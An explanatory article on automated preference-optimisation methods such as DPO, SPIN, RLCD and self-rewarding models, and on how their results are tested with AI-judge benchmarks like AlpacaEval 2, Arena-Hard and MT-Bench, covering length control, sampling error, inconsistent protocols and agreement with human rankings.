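# How automated preference-optimisation methods are tested: benchmarks, baselines and consistency across models

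## How a model makes its own preference data, and how such methods are tested

Preference optimisation is one of the last stages in training a language model. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and developers then usually train it to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference optimisation comes next and trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Originally, people chose the better response, which is slow and expensive. In automated preference optimisation, the model being trained or another AI chooses instead, with few or no human labels.

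Developers now use such data to train released models. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of open, Arabic-centric language models, describes a set of more than 200,000 preference comparisons. To make part of this set, the developers gave the model's own responses to a frontier model, which criticised them and supplied a preferred answer. Papers that propose a new method of this kind usually report that it raised some score. The value of that result depends on where the comparisons came from and which other models the researchers trained as baselines.

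### The preference pair and the DPO loss

The unit of training data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

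Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on such pairs without reinforcement learning and without a separate reward model (a model that scores responses). Their method, DPO, minimises the following loss, written here for a single pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big), \qquad d_w = \log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)}, \qquad d_l = \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}$$

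$y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to the prompt, and $p_0(y)$ is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint (the model before preference optimisation). Each logarithm therefore measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The margin is the difference between the two logarithms, multiplied by the constant $\beta$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1.

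That number can be read as a probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their hidden quality scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that $\beta$ times the log-ratio can stand in for such a score, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference because both responses answer the same prompt.

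At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response later has a log-ratio of +2 (about seven times as likely as before) and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3 (about a twentieth as likely), then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62 and the loss falls to about 0.47. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between them. The chosen response can therefore become less likely while the loss goes down.

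The formula does not account for who labelled the responses or whether the labels are correct. The further the model's log-ratios are from the labelled order, the larger the update. If the labels in the example were swapped, the loss would be about 0.97, and the pair would produce a larger update than it does with correct labels. Wrong labels are therefore a bigger concern when no human has checked them.

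### Four ways to make pairs without human labels

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes three steps in making preference data: producing candidate responses, judging them, and turning the judgements into training examples. Automated methods differ mostly in how they produce and judge the responses.

A model can create preference data by scoring its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first used a small set of human-written examples to train a model to answer prompts and score responses. The model then wrote four responses to each prompt and scored them out of five, and the researchers trained it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. Because the scores vary between attempts, the model scored each response three times and the researchers took the average. If the highest and lowest scores were tied,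 they didn't use the pair.

A method can also build preference pairs without a judge, by always ranking a fixed target response above the model's own. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) took their targets from the human-written responses in an SFT dataset. Their method, SPIN, always uses the human response as the chosen one and a response from the previous round's model as the rejected one. SPIN needs no annotator, but the fixed target limits how far the model can improve. Chen and colleagues proved that training reaches its optimum only when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the target data, at which point the model can learn nothing more from the pairs.

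A third approach uses the instruction to determine which response is labelled as preferred. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gave a model the same conversation twice, once with a note that the assistant's reply should be harmless and once with a note that it should be harmful. The reply to the harmless instruction automatically became the chosen response. *RLCD* then used these pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, while later methods train on such pairs directly with DPO. Pairs can also be labelled by model size instead of instruction. One rule takes the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as chosen and that of the 0.6-billion-parameter version as rejected. According to *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 both used this kind of pairing.

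Finally, a stronger model can act as annotator. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used this approach to build UltraFeedback, a dataset that appears in nearly every experiment in this field. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Other methods, such as Direct Nash Optimization, use the annotator to judge new responses from the model being trained. Direct Nash Optimization also includes a response from the stronger model in the comparison.

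"Without human labels" means only that humans did not compare the responses. The model still learns from other sources. SPIN uses human-written responses, and using GPT-4 as an annotator passes on some of GPT-4's abilities.

### Accuracy and on-policy sampling

The two most important properties of preference pairs are their accuracy and whether they are on-policy. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response really is better. Responses are on-policy if they were sampled from the current or a recent version of the model being trained. *Self-Steering Optimization* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead treats a response as more on-policy the more likely the model was to produce it. The two definitions of on-policy usually agree, but not always.

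On-policy pairs are desirable because half of what the loss does is make the rejected response less likely. If the model would hardly ever have written that response, there is little probability to remove. A fixed dataset also becomes outdated as training moves the model away from whatever produced the responses.

Keeping responses on-policy can make their labels less accurate. Two responses sampled from one model for the same prompt are fully on-policy, but they are often about equally good, and an AI annotator's labels are least reliable for such pairs. In an example from Yang and colleagues, both responses help a user smear somebody, yet the scoring model put the probability that one was better at 0.58. Contrasting instructions make the responses differ more in quality, so the label is more reliable. However, the worse response then comes from a model told to misbehave, and the same model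 might almost never give it in reply to the plain prompt. That low probability would make the response off-policy even though the model generated it.

The value of on-policy sampling depends on the model. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that it helps most when the starting model seldom produces the best responses. Where good responses are already likely, plain supervised training on existing data can be enough. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained each of three starting checkpoints with DPO, once on UltraFeedback's ready-made responses and once on the model's own. PairRM, a preference model, labelled both sets, so the labels followed one standard. The scores are length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares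 the model's responses with reference responses and a correction removes the advantage of length.

| Starting checkpoint | Before training | After UltraFeedback responses | After the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on UltraFeedback's. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own, and Phi-2 got slightly worse. Sun and colleagues propose that training has an early stage that needs varied responses and a later one that needs good ones. The three models differ in too many other ways for the table alone to establish this, but a second round of training on Zephyr gives stronger evidence. After one round on UltraFeedback responses, another such round added 3.0 points,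 while a round on Zephyr's own responses added 12.5. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that Zephyr with only SFT produced few responses worth choosing, while UltraFeedback included responses from GPT-4 and other far stronger models.

That reading also resolves an apparent conflict with theory. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that on-policy DPO, which draws new responses after each update, has an exponential advantage in the worst case over any method that samples only from the starting model. The theorem compares a model's new responses with its old ones and does not cover responses from a better model.

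### The parts of a test

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) tested an alternative to the DPO loss in four set-ups. In one of them, the starting checkpoint, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM was the annotator, and the response it ranked highest became the chosen one and the lowest the rejected one. The training budget covered only one round of generation. The baselines were eight other losses, including DPO. GPT-4 models judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), Arena-Hard (500) and MT-Bench (80).

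Each of these choices can change the result. Meng and colleagues ran the same comparison starting from models they had trained themselves with SFT on open data, because they could not tell whether the released instruct checkpoints had already gone through preference training. A method that improves a fresh SFT model may bring a smaller gain on a checkpoint that has already had such training.

The source of the prompts matters more than their number. Cui and colleagues took some of UltraFeedback's prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many researchers also use as a benchmark, so anyone who trains on UltraFeedback and tests on TruthfulQA has to check for overlap.

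Budgets for generating and labelling data are hard to equalise. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO, which generates and labels new pairs every round, consistently beats DPO on a fixed dataset, but that the repeated generation and labelling take a lot of resources. Even within a single round, methods that produce the same number of pairs may need very different amounts of labelling. Melikidze and colleagues count the responses an annotator must look at per prompt: none for the large-against-small Qwen rule, two for a random pair, four for UltraFeedback's procedure, and all 30 candidates for a rule that pairs the best with the worst.

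The annotator, which makes the training pairs, and the judge, which scores the finished model, should be different models. Otherwise the trained model may have learned that particular judge's preferences. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for both roles in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, a re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization. They warn readers about this and about basing each result on a single run.

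### What each baseline isolates

The easiest comparison is with the starting checkpoint. A gain over it is the combined effect of the new text, the extra training steps, the annotator's preferences and the method itself.

An SFT baseline trains on the same text without comparing good responses with bad ones. Yang and colleagues trained one model to imitate only the responses to good instructions, which shows how much the contrast with responses to bad instructions adds. Chen and colleagues instead continued SFT on data that their checkpoint had already seen. Its scores stayed flat or fell, while SPIN raised the average on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, so more training on the same examples does not explain SPIN's gain. When a stronger model contributes responses, the relevant comparison is SFT on those responses, since imitation alone might deliver much of the improvement.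 Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this comparison.

One baseline keeps the DPO loss but replaces the model's self-made pairs with a labelled dataset. If that dataset is UltraFeedback, the baseline doesn't test the method against human judgement, because GPT-4 supplied the labels. It also changes both the annotator and the source of the responses at once. Self-made pairs can do better even if their labels are worse, because they are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote the responses. Xiang and colleagues suggest this as a reason UltraFeedback did worse in their trials.

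Papers that report "DPO on UltraFeedback" may have used different training sets. The original procedure pairs the best of the four responses to each prompt with a random one of the other three. Tsai and colleagues paired every response that averaged five with every response that scored at least two points lower. Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-4's labels with PairRM's. A new method could beat DPO trained on one of these sets and lose to DPO trained on another.

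The most demanding baseline is a simpler automated method, because it can differ from the new one in a single component. Melikidze and colleagues kept the base model and the prompts fixed and varied only the rule that picks two responses for labelling. If a complex rule cannot beat random selection under those conditions, the added complexity has not improved the results.

### Gains over the checkpoint and gains over a rival

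A large improvement reported in a paper can owe little to the paper's own idea. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct trial of *SimPO*, training with SimPO raised the starting checkpoint's LC win rate from 26.0% to 44.7%, a gain of 18.7 points. Ordinary DPO achieved about three quarters of that gain, reaching 40.3%, so SimPO's new loss added 4.4 points. SimPO's advantage over DPO also depends on the benchmark. In the trial that started from an SFT-only Mistral-7B, SimPO beat DPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, both scored 7.3 out of 10, compared with the checkpoint's 6.3.

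A change in set-up can also affect a method's gain over its starting checkpoint differently from its gain over a simpler method. Yang and colleagues asked human raters to compare helpfulness and reported each comparison as two scores that add up to nine. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the training pairs, RLCD beat the starting checkpoint by 6.52 to 2.48 and the simpler method, in which a model scores two ordinary samples, by 5.88 to 3.12. When a 30-billion-parameter model produced the pairs, RLCD's lead over the checkpoint was nearly the same, at 6.42 to 2.58, but its lead over the simpler method almost disappeared, at 4.51 to 4.49. A reader who saw only the comparison with the checkpoint would have concluded that RLCD carries over well to the larger model.

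A gain over a rival method depends on how well the researchers ran that method. Meng and colleagues found that tuning the hyperparameters (settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate) was crucial for every loss they tried, including DPO. Tsai and colleagues trained two competing methods, tuning only the learning rate. Both produced models that performed worse than the starting checkpoint, and Tsai and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion about either method.

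## Win rates scored by an AI judge

SimPO's 4.4-point lead over DPO is the difference between their win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The size of that lead depends on the baseline responses, the judge model and the number of prompts. Papers on preference optimisation usually report AlpacaEval 2 alongside Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and each benchmark converts the AI judge's verdicts into a score differently.

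### AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 has a fixed set of 805 instructions, which its developers chose to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, wrote one reference response to each instruction in advance. The tested model responds to the same instructions, and a judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares each response with the reference, with the two shown in random order. For each pair, the judge outputs the probability that the tested model's response is better. The raw win rate is the average of these 805 probabilities, so a model that matched the reference exactly would score 50%.

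Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a model's win rate can change greatly with the length of its responses. They compared new responses from GPT-4 Turbo with the model's own stored responses. The new responses won 22.9% of the time when the prompt asked the model to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible.

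Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if each response had been as long as the reference response. It starts from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on prompt $x$:

$$q_x = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_x - \ell^0_x}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The model term, $\theta$, measures how strong the tested model is relative to the reference. In the length term, $\ell_x$ and $\ell^0_x$ are the lengths of the tested response and the reference response, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi$ measures how much length affects the verdict. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, extra length changes the prediction less and less. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is how difficult the prompt is for the reference model, and $\psi$ measures how closely the tested model's results follow that difficulty.

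Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then held these values fixed and fitted $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately, so that a new entry doesn't change the scores of older ones. To get the LC win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_x \sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)$$

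For example, if a model with $\theta = -0.5$ and $\phi = 0.8$ answers a prompt of neutral difficulty ($\gamma_x = 0$) with a response one standard deviation longer than the reference, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The predicted chance of winning is then $\sigma(0.11)$, about 53%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 38%.

The LC win rate is therefore the output of a fitted regression, not a count of wins, and a developer could exploit this by cutting off responses on prompts where the model does badly. The regression would attribute the losses to the short responses, and the correction would raise the win rate to compensate. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on $\phi$ so that the regression explains poor results through the model term first.

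Length control reduces the effect of verbosity but does not remove it. With length control, GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% when instructed to be concise and 51.6% when instructed to be detailed, a smaller gap than without it. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the same one-sentence change to the prompt still raised the score from 21.6% to 33.8%. That 12.2-point difference is almost three times SimPO's lead over DPO. Some of it may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short response can leave out something useful.

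Raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates can lead to quite different conclusions about the same experiment. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested HyPO, a variant of DPO that ignores the frozen reference model wherever that model favours the rejected response. When both methods started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, HyPO had a raw win rate of 47.9% and SimPO had 40.0%, but their LC win rates were 38.9% and 38.4%. Correcting for length therefore reduced HyPO's lead from 7.9 percentage points to 0.5.

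### Arena-Hard

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts that users had sent to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two anonymous models. Li and colleagues began with 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, including specificity, complexity and a need for expert knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Most of the selected prompts are technical problems.

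The reference responses come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo is the default judge. It writes its own solution to the prompt, compares the two responses and rates them on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, because judges can favour a response for its position. This gives 1,000 verdicts per model, which a Bradley-Terry fit converts into a win rate against the reference. Heavy losses lower the score more than narrow ones, so a score of 35% does not mean that the model won on 35% of the prompts.

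The basic score has no correction for length. When Li and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to give more detail, its score rose from 44.5% to 53.5%. They also offer a "style control" version of the score, which includes response length and the density of headings, bold text and lists as terms in the Bradley-Terry fit. With style control, the same instruction lowered the model's score from 41.7% to 39.8%.

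Papers on new losses often give only the basic score. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests AAO, which gives less weight to words shared by the chosen and rejected responses. When training started from a Llama-3.1-8B model with only SFT, AAO beat SimPO by 10.4 points on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2 it led by 7.2 points in raw win rate but by only 0.9 after length control, so length may account for part of the Arena-Hard lead as well. Length can't be the whole explanation, because when training started from the instruct version of the model, AAO's raw lead on AlpacaEval 2 was just 1.3 points but its lead on Arena-Hard was still 9.2.

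### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench and reported that strong AI judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The benchmark has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, coding and mathematics, and each question has a follow-up. The judge grades one model's responses at a time, from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average grade.

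MT-Bench is poor at telling models apart. Li and colleagues measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They used 20 well-known models, ranging from Vicuna-33B to GPT-4 Turbo, which make 190 pairs. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, AlpacaEval 2 with length control 83.2% and Arena-Hard 87.4%. Versions of one checkpoint trained with different losses are much more alike than these models, so they are harder to separate.

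One cause is the small number of questions. If a model's grades vary across questions with a plausible standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 80 questions has a standard error of 2/√80, or about 0.22. Two models would need to differ by about 0.6 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Grading each response separately also makes models harder to distinguish, because two good responses may both get an 8 when a judge that saw them together could still tell which was better. The grades also bunch near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for improvement.

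In recent results, competing methods have similar MT-Bench scores. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, tested DMAPO, a method that trains on the small share of a model's own responses that several AI evaluators clearly agree are good or bad. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 7.41 on MT-Bench before training and 7.50 after DMAPO, while the best rival method reached 7.42. In the trial of AAO from the SFT-only Llama model, AAO scored 7.52 on MT-Bench and SimPO 7.47, although the two were 10.4 points apart on Arena-Hard. Scores for individual subjects rest on even less evidence, because the benchmark's 80 questions are split among eight categories.

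### From win rates to Elo points

The Bradley-Terry model, which the DPO loss applies to pairs of responses, can also rank whole models by giving each model a strength in place of a response's quality score. Fitting it means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. If each model has been compared only with the reference, the fit adds no information, because the difference in strength is the log-odds of the win rate $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The fit is useful when different models have been compared with different opponents, as on Chatbot Arena. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which produces that site's rankings, also adjusts the weights so that models with few comparisons are treated fairly.

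Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same kind of strength in larger units. A lead of $D$ Elo points corresponds to a win probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

With $D = 295$, $10^{-D/400}$ is about 0.183, so $P$ is about 84.5%. One unit of Bradley-Terry strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

The conversion makes the gap between two methods easier to interpret. SimPO's win rate of 44.7% and DPO's of 40.3% correspond to odds of 0.81 and 0.68 against the reference. The ratio of these odds is about 1.2, so under the Bradley-Terry model SimPO would beat DPO in 54.5% of direct comparisons, a lead of 31 Elo points. This assumes that the judge's preferences fit a single scale of strength, which may not be exactly true.

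The same gain in win rate can also represent different gains in strength. Going from 50% to 55% takes 35 Elo points, while going from 90% to 95% takes 130. The choice of reference determines where in the win-rate range a comparison falls.

### How much of a difference is chance

The prompts in a benchmark are a sample of the things people might ask. A different 805 prompts would have given every model a somewhat different score. If each prompt produces a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ over $n$ prompts is

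$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ = 0.5 and $n$ = 805, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. The actual figure is a little smaller because AlpacaEval 2 records probabilities instead of plain wins and losses. The difference between two independent evaluations has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.5 points. Two scores therefore have to differ by 1.96 times that, or about 5 points, to be significant at the usual 95% level. For Arena-Hard, the threshold is about 6 points with 500 prompts and 5 with 750. LC win rates come from the same 805 verdicts, so they also have sampling error, but this formula does not give its exact size.

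Researchers can lower the threshold with a paired test, because the methods they compare nearly always respond to the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for both models, and this shared variation cancels if one subtracts the two results prompt by prompt and calculates the standard error of the differences. If two methods score about equally but get different outcomes on 30% of the prompts, the standard error of the gap is √(0.30/805), or 1.9 points, and the threshold is 3.8 points. If they get different outcomes on only 15% of the prompts, the threshold is 2.7 points. SimPO's 4.4-point lead falls just short of the threshold for independent evaluations but might well pass a paired test. Readers can run that test only if the researchers publish the verdict on every prompt.

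The judge can also compare two trained models directly. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare DMAPO's responses with SimPO's on 129 prompts kept out of training. DMAPO won 50.4% of the comparisons, lost 27.1% and tied the rest. Its net advantage of 23.3 points, with a margin of error of about 15, is good evidence that GPT-4o prefers DMAPO's responses to SimPO's. Yao and colleagues also report net advantages of 27.2 and 31.8 points over two other methods, but 129 prompts are too few to tell which of the three rivals is strongest.

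Published error bars can be too narrow. On the July 2024 leaderboard in Timmli's *Arena-Hard-Auto Leaderboard UI*, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 82.6%, with an interval of about 2 points either way. The formula for 500 independent wins and losses gives 3.3 points. The graded verdicts, which vary less than plain wins and losses, may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is that Li and colleagues calculate the interval by resampling the comparisons many times and refitting the scores. If each resample treats the two verdicts on a prompt as independent, the interval comes out too small, because those verdicts usually agree.

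Other error bars measure the spread across runs. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) tests COALA, which freezes the language model and trains a small module on top of it. In one trial on Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports LC win rates of 40.90 ± 0.09 for COALA and 40.68 ± 0.10 for DPO over three runs. The gap of 0.22 points is too small to show a difference between the methods, because sampling error alone is around 1.7 points with about 800 prompts. The ± values make the methods look distinct because they leave out this error.

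A narrow lead is weaker evidence when many methods are compared than when only two are, because the best of many scores is more likely to be high by chance. Yuan, Yu and colleagues compared nine methods, including their own. If nine methods were equally good and their errors independent, the top scorer would still be expected to finish about 2.6 points above the group's average on 805 prompts.

### One benchmark name, several protocols

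Comparing two scores assumes that they come from the same test, but researchers often keep a benchmark's name while changing its parts. Yuan, Yu and colleagues followed the standard AlpacaEval 2 protocol, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reference. Li, Yin and colleagues kept the reference responses but used GPT-4.1 as judge. Feng and Pilanci had GPT-4o compare responses with those from GPT-4 and excluded ties. Yao and colleagues used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions with reference responses from text-davinci-003, a much older OpenAI model, and say that this is not the standard configuration.

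Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, made the largest change to the AlpacaEval 2.0 setup. They tested f-RPO, a family of losses for training on a ranking of several responses instead of a pair. Their "AlpacaEval 2.0" keeps the usual 805 instructions but uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and compares each trained model with its own starting checkpoint.

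Each of the five papers trained some model with DPO or, in the case of Haldar and colleagues, with a version of DPO for rankings:

| Paper | Judge and reference responses | Starting checkpoint | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, Yu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo for both (standard) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1% LC |
| Li, Yin and colleagues | GPT-4.1 as judge; GPT-4 Turbo's responses | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32.6% LC |
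| Feng and Pilanci | GPT-4o as judge; GPT-4's responses; no ties | Mistral-7B after SFT | 17.7% LC |
| Haldar and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini as judge; starting checkpoint's responses | Llama 8B base model | 48.6% raw |
| Yao and colleagues | text-davinci-003's responses | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4% LC |

On benchmarks with the same name, Yao and colleagues report a win rate for DPO almost three times as high as Yuan, Yu and colleagues do, a gap of 57 points. Both groups started from the same release of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their training sets and settings differed, but most of the gap must come from the reference responses, because the untrained checkpoint already scored 93.2% against text-davinci-003, the reference Yao and colleagues used. DPO slightly lowered that score, so their higher win rate does not show that DPO worked better for them.

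Such a weak reference also shrinks the differences between methods' scores. DMAPO raised the checkpoint's score from 93.2% to 95.5%. That 2.3-point gain corresponds to about 76 Elo points, whereas a rise from 50% to 52.3% would correspond to 16. Comparing raw percentage-point gains across the two protocols would therefore badly understate DMAPO's improvement.

When the reference is the model's own starting checkpoint, even scores from the same paper may not be comparable. The best version of f-RPO reached 94.8% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 55.3% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Each model had a different reference, so these scores don't show that the smaller model is better. The starting checkpoints had no instruction tuning, and a checkpoint that rarely gives a usable response is easy to beat. The win rate measures improvement over the checkpoint, so the 48.6% in the table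 means that, according to the judge, the ranking version of DPO left the 8-billion-parameter model no better than before. Methods trained from the same checkpoint can still be compared with each other, because they share a reference.

The effect of a new judge is harder to isolate from these papers because each group trained its own models. The 2.5-point difference between the first two rows of the table is within sampling error. Li and colleagues give cleaner evidence by testing four judges on the same benchmark, Arena-Hard. Separability was 87.4% with GPT-4 Turbo and 81.6% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so GPT-4 Turbo's scores separated some pairs of models that Llama's did not.

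Leaving out ties also moves a score away from 50%. A model with 30 wins, 50 losses and 20 ties scores 40% if each tie counts as half a win, and 37.5% if ties are left out. Some software reports a different quantity. For example, *alpaca_eval* in the EvalScope evaluation toolkit uses the standard judge and reference but gives only the raw win rate.

Researchers also choose their own decoding settings, which control how a model generates text from tokens (words or parts of words). *RainbowPO* (2024) used a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.1 and a limit of 4,096 new tokens. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and top-p restricts that choice to the fewest most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set value. At 0.1, one token is usually enough, so the model almost always picks the most likely token, whatever the temperature. A higher top-p would give more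 varied responses, and a lower token limit could cut some responses short.

Different groups can get different scores for the same model. Meng and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any further training, and Sun and colleagues measured 24.6%. Since neither group had changed the model, the 1.4-point difference must come from how they generated or judged the responses. A new method's score is therefore best compared with baselines that the same researchers ran, rather than with numbers copied from an earlier paper.

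### Current versions and judges

AlpacaEval 2 still has its original set-up, and the project's own package, Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-eval*, recommends GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge. Yuan, Yu and colleagues were still using this judge in 2026, more than two years after OpenAI released the model. Keeping an old judge lets researchers compare new results with old ones. However, the table shows that many researchers now use newer judges instead, and they have not settled on a common replacement.

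Two versions of Arena-Hard are in use. LMArena, which maintains the benchmark, released version 2.0 in about spring 2025. Its *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection is dated 24 April 2025, and the change log of its *arena-hard-viewer* lists the release. For version 2.0, the set-up script in NeMo Skills, an evaluation toolkit, downloads 750 questions and baseline responses generated by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Researchers working on preference optimisation have been slow to switch. Yuan, Yu and colleagues used the first version, and Li, Yin and colleagues used its GPT-4 reference with GPT-4o as judge.

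Developers of complete models do report scores on version 2.0. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*, used it to check whether training a 30-billion-parameter model to handle audio had reduced its ability with text. The text-only original scored 83.5% and the audio version 81.6%. With 750 prompts, a difference of 1.9 points is within sampling error. These scores cannot be compared directly with the 35.2% that the best 8-billion-parameter model trained by Yuan, Yu and colleagues scored on the first version, because the prompts and the reference responses both changed.

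## Whether judge scores reflect human preference

A win rate on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard measures what an AI judge prefers, which is useful only if people tend to prefer the same responses. Most of the evidence that they do comes from ranking well-known models by benchmark score and comparing that order with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes.

### Validation against Chatbot Arena

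Dubois and colleagues validated the LC win rate on 38 models that had both an AlpacaEval score and an Arena rating. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The raw win rate had a correlation of 0.94 with the Arena, and the LC win rate had 0.98. With 38 models, a model's two positions typically differ by almost four places at 0.94 and about two at 0.98. The improvement is suggestive but could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

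The 0.98 correlation applies to the default set-up, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reference. Agreement with people may differ when a paper uses another judge. Li and colleagues had four judges score the same 20 models on Arena-Hard. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, 0.932 with GPT-4 Turbo, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Llama-3-70B.

How well a judge agrees with people can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues gave one model two different scoring prompts and compared its verdicts with human rankings of the same responses. The model agreed with people on 65.1% of response pairs when told to award points for five separate criteria, but on only 26.6% when told to choose one of five quality levels.

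Later checks found weaker agreement than the original checks did, especially for AlpacaEval. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with the Arena's April 2025 ranking of 23 models. The lowest agreement figure comes from *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024), whose percentages are consistent with a set of only ten models.

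| Source | Models | Arena ranking used | AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | Overall | 0.98 | – |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | English prompts | 0.919 | 0.932 |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | 0.881 | 0.949 |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 | Style-controlled | 0.746 | 0.905 |
| *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets* | 10 | Overall | 0.297 | – |

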